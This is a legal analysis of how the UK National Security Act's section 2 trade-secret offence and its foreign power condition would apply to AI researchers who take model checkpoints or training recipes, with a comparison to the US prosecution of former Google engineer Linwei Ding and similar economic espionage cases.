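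An agreement can be informal, but it requires more than tolerance. Hall considers a Russian hacking group that the authorities leave alone because it attacks Russia's enemies. Hall thinks calling this an agreement would stretch the language too far, although tolerance may sometimes be evidence that the two sides reached an understanding. By the same reasoning, a country that never prosecutes engineers who arrive with stolen training recipes has not thereby agreed to each theft.

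The link can also run through one or more companies. A ministry might instruct a holding company, which hires a recruiter in London, who approaches the researcher. The Home Office thinks a foreign power's significant control of a company in the chain may be relevant. Each extra intermediary makes it harder to prove that the ministry was behind the request, and harder still to prove that the researcher knew or should have known this.

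### Acting alone

The untasked form of the condition can be met without contact with any state. In one Home Office example, a member of a British intelligence agency offers to sell a foreign state information about intelligence officers working there. The condition is met even though the foreign state declines and reports the offer to the British authorities. The prosecutor also does not have to identify a particular foreign power. A researcher who keeps a checkpoint to sell to whichever government pays most meets the condition before she approaches any of them.

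Hall sees this form as partly an answer to problems of proof. It is difficult to show that a state secretly gave someone a task, especially if the state is chaotic or relies on patriots acting on their own initiative. An agent of one country may also pretend to work for another, in a "false flag" operation. A researcher who intends to help the country the agent claims to represent satisfies the condition even if a different country gets the files.

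However, the prosecutor has to prove a more demanding state of mind when a researcher acts alone. Constructive knowledge applies only to the tasked form, so the prosecutor must show that the researcher actually intended to benefit a foreign power. The Home Office's notes obscure this difference by summarising the two forms together and then adding the knowledge test as if it applied to both.

Plenty of lawful conduct satisfies this form of the condition. Hall's examples include people who argue for arming Ukraine or returning the Elgin Marbles, and businesspeople who promote trade deals. Hall does not think it feasible to restrict the untasked form to the most serious offences, but accepts that the case for it is stronger for some kinds of conduct than others.

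### Who counts as a foreign power

The foreign power condition covers friendly states as well as hostile ones. Hall explains that the Act, like terrorism legislation, applies to all foreign states equally, partly because more countries now have the means to damage British interests. A researcher who takes weights to help the French defence ministry satisfies the condition, as does one who takes them to help Russia's.

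The definition of a foreign power in section 32 covers heads of state in their public capacity, governments and parts of governments, their agencies and authorities, and governing political parties. It includes the governments of territories within a federation, so California and Abu Dhabi qualify separately from the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Jersey and the Isle of Man are not foreign for this purpose.

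The definition also covers authorities responsible for "administering the affairs of an area", but it is unclear how small the area can be. The government's *Sector-specific guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* gives a foreign local authority as an example. The scheme, created by a later part of the Act, is a public register of certain activities that foreign powers direct, and it uses the same section 32 definition, as the Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme enhanced tier* confirms. Hall doubts that every borough council qualifies, since Parliament is unlikely to have meant to include every foreign official body. But he thinks the words cover the regional structure of the Chinese state, which may carry out intelligence work without orders from Beijing. On either view, a provincial government that recruits AI engineers probably counts.

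The list omits state-owned companies, and Hall says this was deliberate. This matters a great deal in AI because governments own or finance many of the organisations that might hire a researcher.

### One researcher, six destinations

Suppose a researcher copies a late checkpoint and the full training recipe during her last two weeks at a British laboratory. Both are trade secrets, and she has no permission to copy them. The versions of this example differ only in who her next employer is.

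If she joins a private start-up in Toronto that has no state money, she has probably committed no offence under section 2, however serious the theft. The prosecutor would have to prove that a government was secretly involved or that she personally meant to help one. Either is possible even if a business will use the recipe because, as Hall notes, a foreign power might want a secret simply to pass it to local businesses. The useful evidence would be messages to or from officials, payments that did not come from the start-up, and anything she wrote about her reasons. A contract to supply the Canadian government with a chatbot would prove little by itself, but it would matter much more if she had taken the checkpoint specifically so that the start-up could fulfil it.

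In a **start-up with state investment**, a government fund might own 12 per cent of the shares. Its money is financial assistance, but if it pays for general costs such as rent, chips and salaries, the government did not provide it for the purpose of obtaining stolen files. That changes if the fund has promised another £20 million once the start-up's model matches the British laboratory's, and board minutes show the founders telling the fund that their new recruit will bring the recipe. A prosecutor would want the investment agreement, the minutes and the terms of any bonus that depended on what she delivered. They would also need evidence of what she knew about the investment, since a new employee may never see the list of shareholders. The OECD describes a similar distinction in the rules of a foreign influence register, where funding counts as direction only if it comes with conditions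 or expectations about its use.

A **state-owned company** is harder to classify. Parliament left such companies out of the definition of a foreign power, so the more convincing approach is to treat the company as a possible intermediary and ask whether the government was using it to get the recipe, which Hall calls a question of fact. A prosecutor could instead argue that anything done for a company is done for the government that owns all of it, but that would bring state-owned companies back into the definition. A state telecoms company that wants the recipe to cut its own costs may be acting much like any private rival. Written instructions from a ministry would suggest that the government was using the company, as would a report to the ministry once the files arrived. If the country's governing party has a committee inside the company and the committee asks for the files, the prosecutor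 can rely on the party, which is itself a foreign power.

A publicly funded salary from a state university is not enough to satisfy the condition. The guidance on the register states that universities, laboratories and research institutes are not foreign powers merely because a foreign power owns them. The prosecutor would need something more specific, such as a defence ministry grant for reproducing the British laboratory's results, or a supervisor who also works for the government and asked her to bring the files. But a researcher should be careful about relying on advice about the register, because registration depends on direction by a foreign power, whereas section 31 lists collaboration separately. Wonkhe's *The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme has sector-specific implications* advises universities that a genuine collaboration does not count as direction. A researcher who worked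 with a government body to obtain the recipe could therefore have nothing to register and still satisfy the foreign power condition.

A **government talent programme** is the easiest of the six for a prosecutor, because a ministry or government agency usually runs it. But the programme may only be paying her to move and do research. The important documents are the call for applicants, her application and the contract. If the form asks what technology she can bring and she names her employer's unpublished recipe, the ministry's acceptance looks very much like agreement. The ministry does not have to specify which files to take. The Home Office says "course of conduct" covers a person whom a foreign power has tasked in general terms but not with the particular act. If she promised only to teach and publish, and took the files because she was nervous about the new job, the programme was probably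 not paying her to take them.

The last destination is a **Gulf laboratory backed by a sovereign fund**. The prosecutor must first establish the fund's status. If the law that created it makes it an arm of the government, it is probably a government agency and therefore a foreign power. If it is an ordinary state-owned company, the prosecutor must rely on the government itself as the foreign power. Money from a ruler's private fortune would also make the case harder, because a head of state counts only in their public capacity. The laboratory is a separate body in any case, so the prosecutor must still connect the government to the taking of the files. Evidence might include officials' part in recruiting her, or free computing time that the government offered in return for a model based on the British one. If the laboratory advertises its national mission, she will find it harder to claim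 she didn't know the state was involved. But an ambitious national AI strategy does not show that the government wanted anyone to steal for it.

In all six cases, her own intention could also satisfy the condition. If she writes to a friend that she took the recipe so that her home country would stop falling behind, the prosecutor may not need the new employer's records. "Country" is a little ambiguous, since she might mean its people or its businesses, and section 31 requires an intention to benefit the state. A message that mentioned the government or the army would be better evidence.

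### Foreseeing a gain and intending one

Most researchers who take files are probably thinking about their own careers. Suppose a researcher joins a foreign state-owned company only for a better salary, but realises that the government will gain if the stolen recipe works. The Home Office would say that she intends to benefit the government. According to its notes, the test is met if a person "is aware that their conduct will benefit the foreign power" and goes ahead, even if their motive is money or revenge on the UK.

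The notes are not law, and section 31 uses the word "intends". In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords said that a jury may find intention where a result was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. That supports the Home Office to some extent, since being aware that something *will* happen is close to knowing that it is virtually certain. But *Woollin* leaves the conclusion to the jury and would not cover a researcher who thought only that the government might benefit. Lord Devlin took a wider view in *Chandler*, that a person's purposes include the probable results of their acts, but he was interpreting the word "purpose" in an older statute.

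The Act sets no clear minimum for the size of the benefit. Hall observes that it does not qualify the word "benefit" and that small acts seem to be enough. If a government owns 12 per cent of a start-up and a stolen recipe adds £10 million to the company's value, the government's shares are worth £1.2 million more. The private start-up in Toronto will pay tax on any extra profit, and an educated employee knows this. If awareness of any gain were enough, almost every theft for a foreign business would satisfy the condition, and leaving state-owned companies out of section 32 would have achieved very little.

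A court could avoid that result by ignoring ordinary by-products such as tax and dividends, and asking whether the researcher meant the state to benefit from the secret itself. This is probably the better reading for section 2, where nothing else separates commercial theft from a national security offence. However, Hall's examples of trade deals and museum campaigns suggest that Parliament accepted a very broad condition and relied on the other elements of each offence to protect people. The commercial and public gains will also sometimes be hard to tell apart, as when a wholly state-owned company builds models only for government departments. A researcher who knows that and hands over the recipe could hardly say that the benefit to the government was a by-product.

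### When the link has to exist

People often take files before they know what they will do with them. Suppose the researcher copies the recipe on 3 March as a souvenir of her best work. On 10 September she joins a foreign government's laboratory. A training run there keeps failing, and on 25 October she decides to use the recipe. She uploads it on 28 October.

Her copying in March was unauthorised, but no foreign power was involved and she did not intend to benefit one. Section 2 requires the condition to be met "in relation to the person's conduct", so the copying was not an offence under the Act. She then kept the recipe without permission until late October, still with no link to a foreign power. From 25 October she kept it in order to help the government laboratory, which created the link. Retaining a trade secret is one of the acts listed in section 2, so keeping the recipe from that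 date can be an offence. The upload on 28 October was a disclosure and is much easier to prove, because prosecutors would not have to show when she changed her mind.

Joining the government laboratory in September did not by itself establish the link. Under section 31, the condition can apply to a foreign power's staff as it can to anyone else, so the prosecutor still has to prove it. If the drive had stayed forgotten in a drawer, she would not have been keeping it for the laboratory. That would change if someone at the laboratory messaged her to ask whether she still had her old notes and she replied that she did.

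A prosecutor might try to bring the March copying within the offence by treating it as the first step in a longer course of conduct for the foreign government. This would work if an official had asked her in January to learn all she could before leaving, even if nobody mentioned the recipe. It should fail if the first contact came months after the copying, because the condition requires that she knew, or ought to have known, that she was acting for a foreign power, and in March she was not yet acting for one.

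The words "course of conduct" also appear only in the tasked form. For a researcher acting alone, section 31 refers to "the conduct in question", so the prosecutor must show that she intended the specific act charged to benefit a foreign power. A defendant could argue that keeping a file helps nobody until she discloses it. The Home Office evidently disagrees, because in its example the former nuclear employee who has travelled abroad intending to disclose the secret has already committed the offence, even though the example does not mention any disclosure.

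If the police arrest her on 26 October, two days before the upload, they may also consider the offence of preparatory conduct under section 18. Its maximum sentence is life imprisonment, even when the act she was preparing for is a section 2 offence, which has a maximum of 14 years. The section 18 maximum may be so high because it also applies to preparation for sabotage and serious violence.

### The naive defendant

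A researcher may know that she is breaking her contract but have no idea that a state is involved. Suppose a consultancy pays her £2,000 to talk about training large models, then asks for her old laboratory's unpublished results. She sends the results, assuming the client is a private rival, but it is a foreign ministry. She did not intend to benefit a state, so the case depends on whether she ought reasonably to have known that she was working for one.

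An unnamed client and a generous fee should not be enough to show that the researcher ought to have known she was acting for a foreign power, because honest consultancies often offer both. If the consultant also asked which of her former colleagues had security clearance and told her to use a disposable phone, a jury might well decide that she should have known. The test depends on the facts she actually knew, so the prosecutor has to prove that she was aware of these warning signs.

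Hall is concerned about people much less culpable than this researcher. In one of Hall's examples, a foreign business contact asks someone to buy binoculars for birdwatching near a military airfield, and that person fails to see the likely real purpose. In another, someone finds a flat for an embassy official without realising that diplomats normally have other ways to get housing. Hall does not think the law should judge such people as it judges drivers or people who handle guns, who choose to do something with well-known dangers. Foreign powers are crafty and may look for people who will not ask questions.

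The government tried to deal with this in the House of Lords by adding the words "having regard to other matters known to them" to the Bill. It also gave turning a blind eye as an example of when a person ought reasonably to know. Hall still thinks the word "reasonably" leaves such people exposed, but expects prosecutors to filter out many naive defendants, partly by considering how a jury would react.

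That gives prosecutors a lot of discretion, which Hall considers a particular risk under section 2. Because the section has no prejudice test, the foreign power condition is "all that stands between" unscrupulous business rivals, or responsible journalists, and a national security prosecution. Hall concludes that the offence is acceptable only if the condition operates fairly and effectively. This is a practical concern for AI laboratories, since their researchers regularly move between countries and often cannot tell who ultimately pays for a project.

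The Home Office's *Government response to the report of the Independent Reviewer* (2025) does not answer these concerns. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, welcomed Hall's three formal recommendations, on statistics, visits to people in custody, and protest near protected sites. He also acknowledged Hall's questions about the offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service, and pointed to the importance of prosecutorial discretion there. He did not discuss section 2, or naive defendants in general. Jarvis said the Act's tools were already proving more effective than expected, with ten people charged and four convicted. None of the convictions he listed was for taking trade secrets, so they are poor evidence that the condition works fairly in section 2 cases.

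### A thief who serves only a private rival

If no state had any part in the theft and the researcher never meant to help one, she has not committed an offence under section 1 or section 2. Hall points out that prosecutors may still have other charges available when they cannot use the Act.

A prosecutor could charge the researcher under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it a crime to access computer data without authority. The maximum sentence is two years, or five if the person intended to commit a further serious offence. The Act clearly covers a researcher who uses a colleague's password to reach a checkpoint. It may also cover one who was allowed to open the checkpoint for her work. Copying data to another storage device counts as access under the Act, so a prosecutor can argue that permission to use the file at work did not include permission to copy it to her own drive.

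Fraud under the Fraud Act 2006 carries up to ten years in prison. A person commits fraud by dishonestly abusing a position in which she is expected to safeguard someone else's financial interests, if she intends to make a gain or cause a loss in money or other property. A head of model training who sells the recipe for a signing bonus fits that description better than a junior engineer, who may not have that kind of responsibility. Fraud by false representation is another option if the researcher lied about having returned everything so that she would receive a final payment. Ordinary theft is less useful, because the High Court held in *Oxford v Moss* (1978), a case about an exam paper, that confidential information is not property that can be stolen. She could still be guilty of stealing the laboratory's portable drive if she took it.

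None of these offences requires a trade secret or a foreign power. However, when sentencing someone for an offence outside the National Security Act, a judge must treat a link to a foreign power as an aggravating factor and say so in open court. The Home Office says the judge must be sure of the link to the criminal standard, and may hear evidence on it even after a guilty plea. In Scotland, the prosecutor must include the link in the indictment but can prove it with evidence from a single source, although criminal law there normally requires corroboration.

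This uplift uses the section 31 condition, so it requires a link to a foreign power or, since July 2026, to a designated body. A researcher who hacked her old laboratory for a private rival gets an ordinary sentence for computer misuse. The uplift is more useful when the prosecutor can prove the link to a foreign power but not some other part of section 2. For example, the researcher might have broken into the laboratory's servers for a foreign ministry but found only weights that anyone could already download.

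A case at the Old Bailey in July 2026 suggests proving knowledge can be difficult here too. Prosecutors had charged several men over attacks in England on the homes of two exiled Pakistani critics, one a former government adviser and the other a former army officer.

According to Geo News' *UK drops National Security Act, foreign power element in Adil Raja* (2026), the prosecution called the defendants "hired thugs" but told the judge that it would no longer rely on any link to a foreign power. The judge asked whether this was because the men did not know they were acting for one, and the prosecutor said it appeared so. Six of the defendants have pleaded not guilty, and the trials are due in 2027.

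The exchange is not a ruling on section 31. Lack of knowledge may also not have been the only problem, since Geo News reported that police had found no evidence of who ordered the attacks. But prosecutors could have argued that the men ought to have known, and chose not to. A researcher who sold a recipe through an intermediary, believing that the buyer was a private company, could present prosecutors with the same difficulty, whether she was charged under section 2 or with fraud, where the link to a foreign power would matter only to her sentence.

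## What British and American prosecutions show about proof

By early December 2026, almost three years after the Act came into force, no charge under section 2 appears to have been made public. It is hard to be certain because the government does not publish statistics on the Act as it does on terrorism. Hall asked ministers to set a date for publishing some, and reports that the people consulted felt "considerable nervousness" about revealing the country's capabilities to its adversaries.

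One therefore has to look at other offences under the Act and at trials abroad to see how a section 2 trial might go. The most useful foreign trial involved AI technology, and the prosecution lost on the foreign link.

### British cases under other sections

In July 2025 a jury at Winchester Crown Court convicted Howard Phillips of assisting a foreign intelligence service, the offence in section 3. He had offered personal details of Grant Shapps, then the defence secretary, to two undercover British officers he believed were Russian agents. The jury didn't believe his claim that he had been trying to expose Russian spies, and the judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison.

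Under section 3, it is enough that the defendant intended to give material help to a foreign intelligence service's UK-related activities. The foreign power condition does not apply, and prosecutors need not identify a particular service. The prosecution therefore did not depend on a real Russian being involved.

A similar operation could work against a researcher, because the untasked form of the foreign power condition also depends on what she intends. If she hands a checkpoint to an officer posing as a foreign official, recordings of their conversations may prove her intention better than any document. But prosecutors could not use the tasked form, because no foreign power would have asked her for anything. If the laboratory told her she could take the file, she would have its consent, and her conduct would no longer be unauthorised. It would do better to say nothing to her and let the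 police watch.

A pending case is closer to section 2 because it concerns taking information. In October 2026 police charged Teddy Young, a 24-year-old serving member of the Royal Navy, with two offences under the Act. They allege that between November 2024 and May 2025 he obtained, copied, recorded or retained protected information to benefit a foreign power, and that he prepared to disclose protected information, according to ABC News' *Royal Navy member to appear in court on spying charges* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

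One charge concerns what Young allegedly took and the other what he allegedly planned to do with it, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone received anything. A researcher who took a training recipe and was caught before handing it over could face a similar pair of charges, though perhaps only after a long wait. Police first arrested Young in May 2025, more than sixteen months before they charged him, and the navy removed him from his duties in the meantime.

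The public knows very little about the alleged foreign link. Police did not name the foreign power, according to Reuters' *UK police charge member of Royal Navy under National Security Act* (2026). They may have to reveal more at trial, but if national security makes it necessary, section 38 of the Act allows a judge to exclude the public from any part of the proceedings except sentencing. Hall wants judges to use this power with great care, partly because foreign states will seize on any departure from ordinary British justice.

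An AI laboratory may hesitate to report a theft if experts are going to explain its training recipe in open court. Section 38 lets a court exclude the public only on national security grounds, and a risk that competitors will learn the recipe does not meet that test. The laboratory would have to rely on the court's other powers to protect confidential material.

### Arrested before the files are copied

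Section 18, on preparatory conduct, covers "any conduct" by a person who is preparing for one of the listed offences and intends to commit it, or intends that someone else will. The person does not need to have chosen a particular target. A researcher who promises a foreign ministry "something useful" from her laboratory, and asks for access to several projects to look around, may already have committed the offence.

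Suppose she agrees to bring the ministry a checkpoint, buys a portable drive and writes a script to copy the files over the weekend, but the police arrest her before it runs. She has not committed the section 2 offence, because she has not obtained, copied or retained anything without authority. She has probably not attempted it either, because an attempt requires an act that is more than merely preparatory. Section 18 covers this kind of preparation.

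She could in theory get life imprisonment for buying the drive and writing the script, but no more than 14 years for copying the checkpoint or attempting to. Punishing preparation more heavily than the completed theft would be odd, and the 14-year maximum is an obvious guide, but section 18 does not require the judge to follow it.

Section 18 matters less once she has copied the files for the ministry, because she has then already committed the section 2 offence. Prosecutors might still add a section 18 charge for the planned handover, as they seem to have done in Young's case.

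Section 18 is harder to prove than section 2 in one respect. Buying a drive is ordinary and becomes criminal only because of the plan behind it, so prosecutors would need messages, notes or a witness to show what the plan was. Dylan Earl, one of the first people convicted under the Act, admitted section 18 preparation for attacks on two businesses in Mayfair. In his case, prosecutors had Telegram messages in which he discussed his plans with a contact linked to Russia's Wagner group. A researcher who planned a theft alone and wrote nothing down would leave much less evidence of the plan.

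The planned theft must also be one that would meet the foreign power condition. The law is less clear when a researcher ought to realise that her buyer is a foreign ministry but doesn't. If she handed over the recipe, she could be guilty under section 2 because she ought to have known. Section 18, however, requires an intention to commit "acts which constitute an offence". Prosecutors could argue that she intended to hand over the recipe, whatever she believed about the buyer. The defence would reply that nobody can intend to work for a foreign power without knowing it. The defence's reading seems more natural for an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, but the wording allows either.

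### What Linwei Ding took from Google

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, but the espionage convictions stood for less than seven months. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official calling the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

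Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

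The seven categories of trade secret in the indictment cover the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines and systems built from those chips and from chips bought from other companies, a specialised network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. None of the categories covers model weights or a training recipe. In the terms used for British laboratories, Ding took chip designs and a very detailed compute configuration.

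The Department of Justice says he took more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets, while Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The larger figure appears to include everything he transferred, whether or not prosecutors called it a trade secret.

His links were mainly to start-ups. In June 2022, a few weeks after the uploads began, the chief executive of a young Beijing company called Rongshu emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer, for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He spent that winter in China and helped raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, invested in it, and an affiliate of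 the programme received a 7 per cent stake.

The evidence about the Chinese state came later. In November 2023 Ding circulated slides that cited government policies favouring AI. In December he drafted an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at an international level. An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month listed government agencies and universities among its intended customers.

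Google detected further uploads that he made from China on 2 December, and an investigator questioned him about them. He said he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files or either company. Later that month he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. A colleague had been scanning his badge at the office to make it look as though he was there. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

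### Why the espionage convictions failed

The jury took only three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026), but the judge, Vince Chhabria, was harder to persuade.

Every count in the indictment covered a period that ended on 17 April 2023, but the evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind came from that autumn and winter. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria told prosecutors that they had never linked the two. They replied that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the start, and that the uploads and the December download were one continuing crime. Chhabria doubted this because the theft was complete by April, and said the prosecution had not presented the December download to the jury as a separate theft.

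Later that month Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, writing that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts because there was too little evidence that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

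Besides the problem of timing, nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to give the secrets to an official. Even the later evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The ruling also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the American defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) argue that the case shows a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of a foreign benefit.

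On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing against the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

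After losing the espionage counts, the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Governments can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so the sanctions do not show that prosecutors could have proved the missing link.

### Ding's conduct under section 2

If Ding had done the same things in Google's London office, a prosecutor could have charged him under the Act only with keeping the files for the last two and a half weeks before the search, because the Act came into force on 20 December 2023. It is more useful to assume that the Act had applied throughout.

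**Taking the files** would be very easy to prove. Copying and retaining files both count as taking them. Google's logs recorded the uploads, and the files were in his account when the FBI searched it.

**Proving that the files were trade secrets** would take more work. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents did not meet the legal definition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). An English jury would also have to consider whether experts in the field already knew what was in them. Detailed specifications for chips that Google designs for itself are good candidates for trade secrets, since customers can rent the chips without seeing the specifications. A document about standard ways of connecting bought-in chips would be a weaker candidate.

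An English prosecutor would have less to prove about security. American law requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the indictment describes Google's guards, badges, staff training and network monitoring over several paragraphs. Section 2 requires only that such measures could reasonably be expected. The same evidence would still be useful, because it helps to show what Ding knew.

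Prosecutors could easily show that Ding **lacked authority**. He needed access to confidential material for his job, but his contract forbade him to use it for anyone other than Google or to keep copies after he left. They could just as easily show that **he knew he had no authority**, because he disguised the uploads and later signed a false statement that he had deleted his copies. He also didn't tell the investigator about the other thousand files, as he could have done if he had thought he was entitled to keep a record of his work.

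Ding's lawyer complained at the trial that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee", she told the jury, and that is not a crime. Her complaint would be stronger in England. On the theft counts, American prosecutors also had to prove that Ding intended the secrets to benefit someone other than Google, and that he knew or intended that Google would be harmed. Section 2 requires neither, and a breach of the employer's rules can be enough on its own to prove the "unauthorised" element.

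**The foreign power condition** would be by far the hardest element to prove. The tasked form looks hopeless on the trial evidence, because nobody from the Chinese government asked for the files, and the known offers and investment came from start-ups and an incubator. Ding's application to a talent programme was not an agreement with it. Arguing that he ought to have known he was working for China's government would not help, because prosecutors would first have to prove that he was.

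The untasked form would require proof that Ding intended to benefit a foreign power, and the gap in time would make that hard to prove for the copying in 2022 and early 2023. A careful English prosecutor would therefore add a separate charge for retaining the files in December 2023, when Ding was applying to the talent programme and his company was planning to sell to government agencies.

American prosecutors could perhaps have done something similar. The federal statutes also cover possessing stolen trade secrets, and the indictment included possession, but only up to April. Ding's lawyer told the judge that the government could have fixed the defect "with a few sentences". English prosecutors should decide before the trial which act they rely on and what they will say the defendant intended on that date.

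Separate charges would not remove the other weakness, that Ding may only have wanted the Chinese government's money. An English prosecutor could rely on the Home Office's broad reading of "intends", which can cover people who only want money, since a government that buys a working supercomputer presumably benefits from it. But Ding's company, Zhisuan, had not built one. His lawyer said at the close of the trial that he had apparently spent months intending to do things he never did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). It would be hard to show that he regarded a benefit to the state as virtually certain when his company was so far from having anything to sell.

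An English jury might still convict on the December evidence, since the talent programme application mentions helping China, but a prosecutor would be unwise to count on a conviction.

If the jury did acquit, the consequences would be greater in Britain than in America. Ding still has seven convictions because US law has a separate offence of stealing trade secrets that does not require a link to a foreign government. Britain has no equivalent, so prosecutors would need to have charged computer misuse or fraud as well, and those offences do not cover every case in which a departing researcher takes secrets.

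### Benefiting a government or profiting from it

Two Silicon Valley engineers escaped espionage convictions on this point before Ding did. In *United States v Lee and Ge*, prosecutors accused them of taking chip designs for a start-up and seeking money for it from a Chinese government research programme. In 2009 a jury acquitted them on some counts and could not agree on the others. The judge, James Ware, later held that prosecutors had to prove the engineers intended to benefit China's government, and that hoping to receive a benefit from that government was not enough.

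The distinction is sensible but easily blurred. A government research programme usually wants something in return for its money. If the two engineers expected the programme to fund a chip that the Chinese army could use, they would expect both to receive a benefit and to confer one. The important evidence is of what the recipient would give in return. A researcher's grant application would help an English prosecutor, but a promise to deliver her old laboratory's checkpoint in exchange for the grant would be much stronger evidence.

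Prosecutors do better when they can show that the defendant had a buyer. In 2014 Walter Liew received a fifteen-year sentence for economic espionage after selling a DuPont process for making white pigment to companies in China's state-owned Pangang group. Liew had contracts to deliver the technology, so prosecutors did not have to guess what he might do with it.

However, the same facts would be harder to prosecute in England. American law treats a company as a "foreign instrumentality" if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it, and intending to benefit such a company is enough. Parliament left state-owned companies out of its definition of a foreign power. An English prosecutor would have to show that Liew acted for the government behind the company, or that he intended the government itself to benefit.

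The wider American definition has not made companies easy to convict. Pangang was never convicted, and in July 2026 the Department of Justice permanently dropped its fifteen-year-old case against the company. The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* observes that a criminal court is often the hardest and most expensive place to get a result against a foreign competitor. Another state-owned company, the chip maker Fujian Jinhua, was acquitted after a trial before a judge alone. According to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*, the one-page order did not discuss the reasons, so the case should not be cited as a failure to prove foreign benefit, since the judge may have found some other element missing.

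### The American wording and section 31

Section 1831 of title 18 of the US Code makes economic espionage a federal offence, and section 1832 covers ordinary theft of trade secrets.

| | Economic espionage (US, § 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (US, § 1832) | Section 2 of the British Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign link | Intending or knowing that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | None | Acting for a foreign power, or intending to benefit one (or, since July 2026, a designated body) |
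| State-owned companies | Included if the government substantially owns, controls or sponsors them | Irrelevant | Not foreign powers in themselves |
| Is it enough that the defendant ought to have known of the link? | No | Irrelevant | Yes, if they were acting for a foreign power. No, if they were acting alone. |
| Must the owner have taken security measures? | Yes, reasonable ones | Yes, reasonable ones | No |
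| Maximum prison sentence | 15 years | 10 years | 14 years |

The American espionage offence is closest to the form of the British foreign power condition that does not require a foreign power to have tasked the defendant. Ding argued before his trial that a foreign government had to sponsor or coordinate the theft. Chhabria rejected this and also held that prosecutors did not have to prove Ding had disclosed the secrets to anyone, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors in Britain would not have to prove foreign sponsorship, coordination or disclosure against a researcher who acted alone either.

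For such a researcher, the American wording is on its face wider than section 31. It covers someone who *knows* that a foreign government will benefit, while section 31 applies only if she *intends* it. English courts may treat near-certain knowledge as intention, which would narrow the difference. But prosecutors in Ding's case had the wider wording and still lost, so the untasked form of the condition may not be easy to prove, even though it requires no contact with a state.

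The British Act covers more cases than American law when a government is secretly behind a request for research. If a researcher sells results to a consultancy after ignoring a warning that it is a front for a foreign ministry, English prosecutors can argue that she ought to have known whom she was working for. An American prosecutor would have to show that she intended to benefit the foreign government or knew that the sale would, though a jury might infer this knowledge from her efforts to avoid finding out.

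British prosecutors have not yet won a trade secrets case using this advantage, and they do not always try to use it. They did not try in the Old Bailey case about attacks on exiled Pakistani critics.

### Using American verdicts in an English court

An English lawyer could cite Chhabria's ruling as an example of careful reasoning about intention, but it interprets a different statute, and an English judge could ignore it.

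The jury's verdict is even less useful as a guide to the law. The jurors found that Google's documents were trade secrets, which is some indication that ordinary people can follow evidence about AI chips. But the verdict cannot settle whether a recipe made of published settings is a trade secret under section 2, because the jury had no such recipe to consider.

The procedure is different too. In England, the defence would probably have raised the gap in time at the end of the prosecution's evidence, when a judge can stop the case if no properly directed jury could convict. An English trial judge cannot replace a jury's guilty verdict with an acquittal, as Chhabria did, so a convicted defendant has to go to the Court of Appeal. If prosecutors had charged Ding only under section 2, a successful submission would have ended the trial before the jury considered the theft.

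## Open models and university research

Everything Ding took from Google was behind access controls, but much AI research becomes public almost as soon as it is finished, and section 2 does not protect it. Published papers, released code and open-weight models all fail the first trade-secret test because experts in the field can get them. An engineer who sent an open-weight model to a foreign ministry, hoping to help the ministry, would commit no offence under section 2.

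Many open-weight models have licences that forbid certain uses, such as military ones. A foreign army that downloads the weights and ignores these terms may be breaking a contract, but it has not obtained a trade secret.

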